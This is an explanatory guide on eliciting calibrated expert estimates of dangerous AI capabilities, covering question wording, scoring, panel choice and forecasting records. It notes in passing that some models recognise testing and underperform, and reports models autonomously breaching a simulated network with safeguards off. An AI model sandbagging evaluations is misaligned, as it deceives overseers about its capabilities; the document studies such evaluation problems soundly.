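# How to elicit calibrated expert estimates of whether a dangerous AI capability is achievable

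## What is being estimated and why experts are asked

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining experts' judgements and recording them as numbers with stated uncertainty. Analysts use it when existing data and models cannot supply the information they need (Colson and Cooke, *Expert Elicitation*, 2018). AI developers, outside evaluators and governments often lack such information about dangerous capabilities, which are things an AI system can do, or help a person do, that could cause severe harm if misused or uncontrolled. They have to decide whether to release a model, or how heavily to guard it, before any test can show what the model makes possible, so they ask people who know the field for probabilities.

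Three dangerous capabilities recur in AI companies' published safety policies: help with biological weapons, autonomous cyberattack, and the automation of AI research. METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists all three in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* among the thresholds at which companies promise stronger protection.

For biological weapons, most companies set the threshold at help for people without expertise. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), places a model over that threshold when its knowledge, troubleshooting or instructions meaningfully reduce the skill, resources or time that a low-skill attacker would need. Such an improvement in a person's performance through access to an AI system is usually called uplift. For cyberattacks, the concerns range from uplift for human attackers to a system that plans and carries out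 an intrusion without human direction. Automated AI research causes harm less directly, since a system that does the work of AI researchers could make every other dangerous capability arrive sooner and leave less time to prepare. The upper threshold in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at roughly the same cost.

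These definitions depend on words like "meaningfully" and "severe", which no instrument can measure directly. Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

### Why tests do not settle the matter

Some tests of dangerous capabilities would themselves be dangerous. For example, the direct way to learn whether a model lets a novice make a biological weapon would be to have a novice try. Evaluators instead use written questions and harmless laboratory tasks, and someone then has to judge how far the results carry over to the real task. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. The report adds that it was hard to assess how much the difficulty of getting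 materials still held those novices back.

Even when a capability is safe to test, tests become less informative as models improve. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, can rule out a capability only while models still fail some of the tasks. METR's best-known measure is the "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded set of tasks as "nearly saturated", meaning that the strongest models solved almost all of them. The newsletter Understanding AI noted the resulting uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting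 harder to measure.

Harder benchmarks can be built, but building them is slow and expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), written by a METR employee in a personal capacity, estimates that fifty new 32-hour tasks, each attempted by two people for comparison, would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and easily cost more than a million dollars. Models might saturate the set before it was finished.

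A failed test is weak evidence too. Models that fail when testers just ask them the question often succeed with better prompts, tools and supporting software. (Testers also call this work "elicitation", but it doesn't involve questioning experts.) *Frontier Lag* (2026) therefore treats any claim about what a model can do that doesn't describe the set-up as a claim about the set-up only. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) makes the same point about developers' own evaluations, which give a lower bound on capability, not an upper one. Some models can also tell that they are being tested and perform below their ability. To allow for missed capabilities, Google assumes that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a capability than its own assessors do. The exception is AI research, where Google expects no other group to try much harder than it does, so its own rate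 of progress can serve as evidence.

Rare harms are also hard to rule out by testing. If a model does something harmful in a fraction *r* of independent trials, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 3/*r* trials, which is 3,000 for a rate of one in a thousand and 3 million for one in a million. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) concludes that for sufficiently rare harms, no realistic number of clean trials can establish that the harm is absent, and that such a claim has to rest on other kinds of evidence.

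Some decisions also concern models that do not exist yet. The AI company Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) summarises the threshold as met when the company observes *or expects* progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, taken alone, did not meet the threshold, but called that judgement uncertain. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes a European proposal that would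 require developers to forecast when their future systems will pass the highest risk tier that any of their present ones has reached.

Better access to the evidence can still leave experts uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential company material, but much of it had several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were left with significant uncertainty. Cotra, who works at METR but had seen only the public version, read it as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Interpreting such evidence takes expert judgement whether or not anyone organises it, and a formal procedure at least records that judgement in a form others can check.

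### Three senses of "achievable"

People who ask whether a dangerous capability is achievable may mean any of three things. Suppose the question is whether an AI system could shut down a regional power grid.

- **Possible in principle:** nothing we know about computers or power grids prevents some AI system from doing it.
- **Achievable by a given actor:** a particular kind of attacker, with particular resources, could do it by a particular date. An example is a small criminal group with $100,000 and a publicly available model by the end of 2027.
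- **Likely to be done:** such a group will in fact try, and succeed, by that date.

Each claim presupposes the one above it, so the probabilities multiply:

P(done) = P(possible) × P(achievable, if possible) × P(done, if achievable)

One expert might be 95% sure that the attack is possible in principle, give a 40% chance that the criminal group could mount it by the date if it is possible, and think that a group with the ability would go through with it only 2% of the time. The product is 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.0076, or less than 1%. Another expert might give a 2% chance that the attack is possible at all, a 50% chance that the group could mount it if it is, and a 76% chance that a capable group would go ahead. That product is 0.02 × 0.50 × 0.76, which is also 0.0076. Someone who hears only "under 1%" from each will think they agree, and will probably conclude that the technology cannot do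 it. But the first expert is almost sure that it can, and thinks the risk is low almost entirely because few people are willing to attack, which one determined group could change.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, traces a related confusion to the way experts handle ignorance. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those sides, the probability of rolling a star is one third. Your certainty of a star is only one sixth, because you know of just one, while its plausibility is four sixths, because only two sides are definitely blank. Lohn proposes that experts divide their confidence among certainty that an event will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. A stated probability of 25% could stand for a split of 0.25, 0.75 and 0, which is a well-informed judgement, or for 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, which is almost complete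 ignorance. He grants that these quantities are as hard to elicit accurately as probabilities, and that analysts have had less practice with them. The simpler remedy is to say which claim the question is about, and to ask separately about the others if the decision depends on them.

Company thresholds mostly concern the middle claim. Google's threshold for biological and similar weapons refers to uplift for "low to medium resourced actors", compared with what they could do without generative AI. The actor matters because, as CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out, a model can complete an impressive task without giving an ordinary person the ability to cause harm. The Frontier Model Forum likewise warns that information alone may not overcome the need for a laboratory and materials. Google first compares the model's capabilities with the threshold, and considers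 how often people attempt such misuse only when judging whether its safeguards suffice. A low rate of attempts can therefore justify lighter safeguards, but it doesn't change what the model is capable of.

### What makes an estimate good

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of the things to which a calibrated forecaster gives 20%, about one in five occur. Experts do not get this for free. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 applications of one elicitation method between 2006 and March 2015, in which experts also answered questions from their own field with known answers. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, which is that method's term for calibrated. (How to score a whole panel comes later, with the methods for combining estimates.)

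Estimates need to be informative as well as calibrated. An informative estimate of a quantity gives a narrow range, and an informative estimate of a yes-or-no event gives a probability well away from the base rate, the overall frequency of such events. If 40% of the capabilities on a list arrive within a year, a forecaster who says 40% for every item is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which to prepare for. Anyone can sound informative by saying 0% or 100%, but without calibration such an estimate is worse than having none.

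The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average of (*p* − *outcome*)² over all events, where *p* is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible score, and saying 50% every time gives 0.25. The table scores two invented forecasters on whether an AI system would pass each of five tests within a year. Forecaster A always states the base rate, and Forecaster B tries to distinguish the tests the system would pass from those it would not.

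| Test | Passed? | A's estimate | A's squared error | B's estimate | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 2 | No | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 4 | No | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 5 | No | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| **Average** | | | **0.24** | | **0.056** |

Both forecasters expected two passes in total, and two happened. B scores far better because B gave the high probabilities to the tests that were passed. But a single bad forecast could have erased most of B's lead. If B had given test 3 a 5% chance instead of 60%, that test would have scored about 0.90 and raised B's average to roughly 0.20. Five events are also far too few to establish anyone's calibration.

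A low Brier score can be misleading when events are rare. A forecaster who always states the correct base rate *b* has an expected score of *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.24 when *b* is 40% but only 0.0099 when *b* is 1%. A very low score on a list of improbable disasters may therefore reflect only how rare they are.

### Two kinds of error and what they cost

*Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) divides the errors in such estimates into cognitive and motivational biases. A cognitive bias is a systematic gap between a person's answer and the answer a formal rule gives, caused by faulty mental processes. In overconfidence, people overrate their own performance or give ranges that are too narrow. In anchoring, they start from an initial number and adjust too little, as an expert might who starts with last year's model and adds a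 bit. A motivational bias arises when the desirability or undesirability of an outcome, or of its consequences, influences the judgement. It can be deliberate, as when a contractor underestimates costs to win a bid, or unintentional, as when people are too optimistic about when a software project will finish even though nobody is pressing them and they have nothing to gain.

The distinction between cognitive and motivational biases matters because they are corrected differently. Some cognitive errors disappear once the analyst shows the expert the logic or breaks the question into parts. Overconfidence and anchoring are harder to correct, though training and careful question formats reduce them. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt class every motivational bias as hard to correct. Motivational biases also tend to make people who share a stake err in the same direction. If ten employees all want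 a product released, their estimates may share a bias that averaging does not remove.

An estimate that is too low can lead a developer to release a dangerous capability without safeguards, while one that is too high can lead the developer to delay a useful model or spend heavily on protection against something the model cannot do. Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma," in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

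In a simple model, an expert's error matters most when it changes the decision. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and fully prevents a loss of *L*. It is worth taking when the probability of that loss exceeds *C*/*L*. If the precaution is a delay that costs $2 million and the harm would cost $100 million, the threshold is 2%. An expert who says 70% when 40% is right has made a large error, but both figures justify the delay, whereas lowering an estimate from 4% to 1% reverses the decision.

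The second error would barely change the Brier score. When the true probability is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the error adds (*p* − *q*)² to the expected penalty, which is also why honest answers do best under this rule. For the expert who said 1% instead of 4%, the addition is 0.0009.

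## Writing a question that has an answer

Two experts can give different answers to "Can an AI system break into a hardened company network unaided?" without disagreeing about AI. One may be picturing a bank with a security team on duty all night, and the other a mid-sized firm that installs updates promptly but has nobody monitoring its network. They may also differ on whether reading one employee's email counts as breaking in, and whether one success in fifty tries counts as "can". Nobody could score their probabilities later, because the question has no criteria for deciding whether the event has happened.

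Forecasters use resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. For a dangerous capability, the criteria need to specify the actor, its resources, the level of success, the date, and who judges the outcome.

Existing surveys have usable wording for some of this. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not any lab would choose to. This specifies who would build the system and keeps willingness out of the estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, defines success by cost and reliability. Its instructions, quoted in Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's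 "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), count a capability as achieved if the computing costs no more than a professional's pay for the same working time and the system is about as reliable as that professional. However, they let the meaning of "reliably" vary with context.

### The network question, rewritten

Suppose that the organisers of a panel were drafting in September 2026. They knew that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a simulated company network called Zero Energy. They could have written:

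> Will the UK AI Security Institute report by 31 December 2026 that a single AI system solved its Zero Energy network in at least half of ten or more attempts, with no human help after the opening instructions? An attempt counts as a success only if its computing cost was $500 or less.

The answer came on December 1. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models in the title solved the Zero Energy network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The network had stronger security controls than the small one that a model first beat in April, and the institute had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The AI Security Institute put that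 model's median cost at $168, so at least half of the attempts were well within the budget and the question resolves yes.

Even so, the draft leaves open three conditions that made the December test easier than an attack on a real company. One was that no security team was watching the network. An expert who assumed that defenders would notice and remove an intruder might reasonably have said 10%, while one who assumed that nobody was watching might have said 60%.

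The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Whether a question should assume this depends on the decision the estimate will inform. A developer deciding how strong to make its safeguards wants to know what the model can do without them, but a company worried about criminals using the public version wants an estimate with the safeguards on. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. For an organisation with its own security team, the useful question would include active defenders.

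The remaining condition arose by accident, when a setup error gave the models more starting access than intended. If the criteria had required the intended access, the question might have resolved no on a technicality, despite twelve successes in twelve attempts. If the criteria had not mentioned access, forecasters who expected the intended access would have been scored on an easier test. Organisers can't foresee every mishap, but they can write a general rule. For example, a named referee who is not on the panel could cancel the question if they judge that a departure from the test's design probably changed the result. The rule should also cover runs that stop for technical reasons, since the institute's result is for completed runs only.

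Naming the test matters as much as stating the conditions. The security company Irregular tried GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the challenges labelled "Hard" and none of those labelled "Elite". Asked whether the model could pass "the hardest available hacking test", Irregular would have answered no and another tester would have answered yes. Difficulty labels can't safely replace the test's name either, because the model solved a smaller share of the "Medium" challenges (30%) than of the "Hard" ones.

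Asking about only one threshold can also be a poor choice, even when the threshold is clear. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and its successors always did, so the answer changed from no to yes with little warning. The speed of progress surprised even the institute, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Organisers can hedge by also asking about partial progress through the network, or about a single success in ten attempts.

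Any named test is a proxy for what people fear. The sensible way to handle the gap is to ask a second question, in this case how likely a system that solves Zero Energy would be to break into a real company with a security team. This is a conditional forecast, the probability of one event assuming another has happened. It may never resolve, but it shows how much of an expert's worry is about a system passing the test and how much is about that system succeeding in the real world.

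### Splitting a question into steps

Even a clear question may be too large for a panel to answer at once, but it can be split into steps. Suppose an attack requires a system to get into a network, gain administrator rights, and then reach a protected machine. The experts can estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier steps succeeded, and multiply the results. Estimates of 60%, 50% and 50% give 15%. Splitting is worthwhile when different people know about different steps, or when test results exist for some steps but not for the whole attack. It adds little when every step would be as much of a guess as the original question.

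The rule is exact, but people often apply it to the wrong numbers. They estimate each step on its own, as if success at one had no bearing on the next, when the same underlying skill usually helps with all of them. Suppose that the next model is equally likely to turn out strong or weak at hacking:

| Next model | Chance | Success at each step | Success at all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50% | 90% | 72.9% |
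| Weak | 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
| **Overall** | | **50%** | **36.5%** |

An expert who considers each of the three steps separately will correctly put each at 50%, but multiplying those estimates gives 12.5%, about a third of the right answer. Each later question should therefore state that the earlier steps succeeded, as in "The system is already inside. How likely is it to gain administrator rights?" Getting in is evidence that the model is strong, so the right answer rises to 82% for this step and 89% for the last. Multiplying 0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89 gives the correct 36.5%.

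Small errors in each step's probability also compound when a question is split into many steps. Ten steps at 95% each give an overall probability of 60%, but ten at 90% give 35%, and few people can tell a 95% chance from a 90% one. An organiser can make almost anything look improbable by splitting the question into enough steps.

A missing route has the same effect. If the three steps describe one route with a 15% chance of success, and another route has a 20% chance, the true answer is between 20% and 35%, depending on how often both would succeed. In Zero Energy, the models found attack paths that the institute had not intentionally placed. A panel that multiplied probabilities only along the routes it could think of would have missed them. The set of steps therefore needs a branch for "some other way", and the panel should also estimate the whole event directly. If the direct estimate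 is 40% and the product of the steps is 12.5%, the experts have either ignored a correlation or thought of a route that the steps leave out, and it's worth finding out which.

Conditional questions can also form a tree, where each branch starts from a different answer to the previous question. The Forecasting Research Institute experimented with such trees for AI risk between May 2022 and October 2023.

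### How much the wording moves the answer

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues included a randomised experiment on how to ask about dates. Half of the respondents saw fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and gave the number of years until AI would have each chance of having reached a milestone. The other half saw fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave the probability that AI would reach the milestone within each. The two formats gave different results, although they should agree because both produce points on the same curve of probability over time. For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, respondents who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

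The pattern held for narrower milestones too. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) examined the raw answers on automating the work of a retail salesperson. Among people who gave probabilities, the median for 2043 was 50%. Among those who gave years, about 85% put the 50% point at 2043 or earlier. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give them equal weight. An organiser who uses only one format unintentionally shifts the forecast earlier or later.

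Changing "tasks" to "occupations" moved the forecasts much further. The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. Yet an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The same gap of more than sixty years appeared in 2016 and 2022.

This comparison is harder to interpret than the one about dates because the two questions differed in more than one way. Only the tasks version told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the occupations version first asked them about particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and had them name one that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon may make full automation seem further off. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some people took the occupations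 question to be about employers adopting the machines, although the instructions told them to consider only feasibility. Adamczewski found that the tasks result had been reported far more widely than the occupations result. His method of combining the two gives 2073.

Wording can even produce answers that contradict each other. Grace and colleagues asked one random group for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the median was 5%. They asked another group for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. The second scenario is only one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more likely. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine, and describing a particular attack could have the same effect.

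The largest effect comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 survey of the public. When asked for a percentage, 912 college graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten example odds, ranging from 1 in 2 for a coin toss, through 1 in 300,000 for death by lightning, to 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. They then completed the phrase "1 in X", and their median was 1 in 15 million, lower than 5% by a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000.

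The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples, so we can't tell which change caused the difference in answers. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may give a small whole number when asked for a percentage, and odds lower than those of being struck by lightning when the question uses lightning as an example. If so, we learn little from either number about what the person believes.

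Experts may be less easily swayed. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the researcher survey argues that someone who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. It adds that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, and that the effect had been seen only once. These points are reasonable, but nobody had tried the odds version on the researchers. The institute evidently saw a problem too, because *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about its forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, lists better ways of eliciting low probabilities among its research plans.

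### A scenario question and its critics

Even experienced forecasters can write a flawed question, as one item in LEAP's first survey shows. Panellists judged which of three scenarios would best match reality by the end of 2030: slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. In November 2025, Bouchard objected that the "slow" scenario was already very demanding. It included AI that could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots that could load a dishwasher. With no lower option, panellists might take the slow scenario as the least progress they should expect.

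Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that "best matching" covered anything slower than the slow scenario, and that a longer list of scenarios would have tired respondents and made their answers worse. He added that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. On software, at least, events moved towards their view within months, as the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 showed. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, argued that nothing in the answers suggested that most panellists thought the slow scenario was far too high a floor. Bouchard answered that asking a question in only one way cannot reveal the effect of its wording, and pointed to the gap between tasks and occupations, which nobody would have found by asking about tasks alone. This seems right, though it shows only that nobody could tell whether the scenarios distorted the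 answers.

A second problem was easier to settle. The institute had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but panellists had not given that probability. They had predicted what percentage *of the panel* would choose "rapid" in 2030. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why this matters. Take an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel would choose "rapid" with 90% probability if it happened and 20% if it did not. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

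0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

The question about the panel's *share* is also different. For a similar expert, titotal estimates that the best answer is about 35% if the organisers score by squared error and 20% if they score by absolute error. One panellist, a superforecaster (a generalist who has been among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments), admitted misreading the question.

The institute corrected its wording but defended the design. People may not agree in 2030 on how rapid progress was, but organisers can count the panel's votes and reward accurate forecasts of them. Ezra Karger of the institute added that a stubborn panellist's forecast of colleagues' answers is useful separately from the panellist's own view. But one number cannot express both. titotal suggests asking people for their own probability, then adding a question about the panel that organisers can score.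 For the network question, if a panel has to judge whether an attack succeeded, organisers could score each person's probability that *most* members will say yes.

### Checks before launch

A pilot catches misunderstandings that the writers can no longer see. AI Impacts had test respondents say aloud what they thought each question meant as they took its survey. Ordinary testing can still miss problems. In the 2023 survey, 196 people gave an event a lower probability of having happened by a later year than by an earlier one, and others entered a calendar year where the form called for a number of years. Mistakes are also hard to remove once a survey is repeated. An early mistake set the longest period for the "all tasks" question at 40 years instead of 50, and later surveys kept it so their results would be comparable.

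For an important question, organisers should write two versions that ought to have the same answer and assign each expert one at random. With a panel of twelve, six answers to each version are too few to separate the effect of wording from ordinary disagreement. Organisers of a panel this small should instead try both versions on a larger, less specialised group first, or have each expert answer both some days apart and explain any difference.

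The answer scale has to distinguish between the small probabilities that matter to the decision. If a precaution is worth taking at 0.5%, a form that accepts only whole percentages is too coarse, because an expert who believes 0.2% has to enter 0 or 1. An AI company's staff survey whose lowest option was "below 50%" could not distinguish 2% from 49%. A box that accepts decimals and also shows the odds ("0.2%, or 1 in 500") lets people notice when they have entered something they don't mean. If the form includes example odds, every expert should see the same ones, and the organisers should publish them with the results.

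The question must also not reveal how to cause the harm. A question about a named laboratory step can reveal which step specialists regard as the obstacle, and a full set of steps with probabilities is close to a plan that shows where it is likely to fail. The network question avoids this by naming a test and a result without describing the attack. For biological weapons, organisers can do the same with a test held by a trusted body, and keep technical definitions in an annex for panellists who need them. A specialist outside the panel should review the public wording before launch and the answers before publication, since the answers to a harmless question can still list the most promising routes.

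## Choosing the panel

The question about the Zero Energy network could go to someone who breaks into company networks for a living, a professor of machine learning, an engineer at the company that built the model, or a superforecaster. They know different things and have different things to gain from the answer.

### What each kind of panellist brings

Specialists in the hazard, such as professional hackers or virologists with years of lab experience, know where real attempts go wrong. They can estimate how often a promising way into a network turns out to be a dead end, which benchmark scores don't measure. But they often have little experience with current AI systems. A virologist who last tried a free chatbot a year ago may underestimate what a determined user can get from the newest model. Specialists may also overestimate the threat because their funding and standing can rise with it,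 or underestimate it because they spent twenty years acquiring a skill and are reluctant to believe that a machine can supply it.

AI researchers understand how models learn and why a high test score can mislead, but most have never attempted the hazardous task. AI research is also a broad field, and an expert on image recognition may know little about AI agents that hack. Researchers also have careers invested in the technology, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

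Staff of AI companies see new models before anyone else and may know what their employer plans to train next, but confidentiality can stop them from explaining their estimates. Their pay and shares depend on products that a high estimate might delay. Still, an organiser can't tell from someone's employer whether their estimates will lean high or low. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The statement describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

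Superforecasters are practised at starting from base rates and changing their minds in small steps. They have no stake in any particular answer, and they gain from being accurate only on questions that will resolve. Most of them earned the title by forecasting geopolitics, so they have to learn the technical background, but they seem willing to put in the time. In the first three LEAP surveys, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for the median expert, for half the pay.

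### The 2022 tournament

The best-known comparison of experts and superforecasters is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

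| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

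The experts did better on every row, but neither group did well. On the olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and a forecast of 8.6% gets 0.84, where lower is better. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

The experts' advantage disappears outside AI. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts expected 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters 0.32, but the result was 0.01. On all of these questions the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations,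 which could easily be due to chance.

Experts have not always predicted AI progress more accurately than forecasters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites comparisons from 2023 in which both groups underestimated progress and the experts were further off.

Combining participants' forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between participants. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Knowledge and effort also mattered, since a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the 3rd percentile. Individual participants failed to beat two rules that need no expertise: assume that nothing changes, or assume that the current trend continues. The group median may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions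 about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The later record gives little support for expecting a panel to beat a trend line in AI, even though things change faster there.

### The record since 2025

The institute began LEAP in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first three surveys drew on 339 experts: computer scientists, economists, AI industry employees and policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. The institute pays prizes for accuracy.

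In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, compares its forecasts and several others with what happened. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that experts also underestimated it, and that company leaders slightly overestimated it. The table gives the main comparisons. Its forecasts are medians from LEAP's experts, except the last, which comes from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey.

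| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% by about the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that a model completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
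| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | 20% | OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 | Happened in 2026 |

FrontierMath shows how hard it is for experts to forecast better than a simple trend. By Murphy and colleagues' figures, the best score had risen from about 1% in June 2024 to 19% when the panel answered a year later. A straight line through those two points reaches 75% around the middle of 2028, two and a half years before the panel's forecast date. Even that line rose much too slowly, since it gives about 41% for September 2026, well below the actual score.

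The coding result is weaker evidence than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% just after the survey closed, matching the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030. But a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems at the time. The model solved five, and the 2026 forecast of 14% corresponds to about two, so the forecast missed by three problems. Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025, and the experts' forecast was too low on either figure.

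The experts' forecast for task length began to look cautious within three weeks of the survey opening. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the record as 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes on May 8, while the survey was still open, though Todd dates it to April. That increase was more than four-fifths of the gain that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

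The largest surprise was in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one of them when the panel answered. The News International's *AI rumors spark frenzy over two Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the other six, the Navier–Stokes problem, after about 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours. By October, according to Todd, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

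AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the 2024 survey as the largest of its kind at the time, and its respondents had all published at leading AI venues. Todd reports that their median was about 2054, almost three decades too late. LEAP's 20% is easier to defend, since one in five events given a 20% chance should happen. Its experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter of them at 10% or below and a quarter at 50% or above. Seventeen forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030, but their question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Todd notes that formally validating the Navier–Stokes solution could take several years, so the question may stay open for some time.

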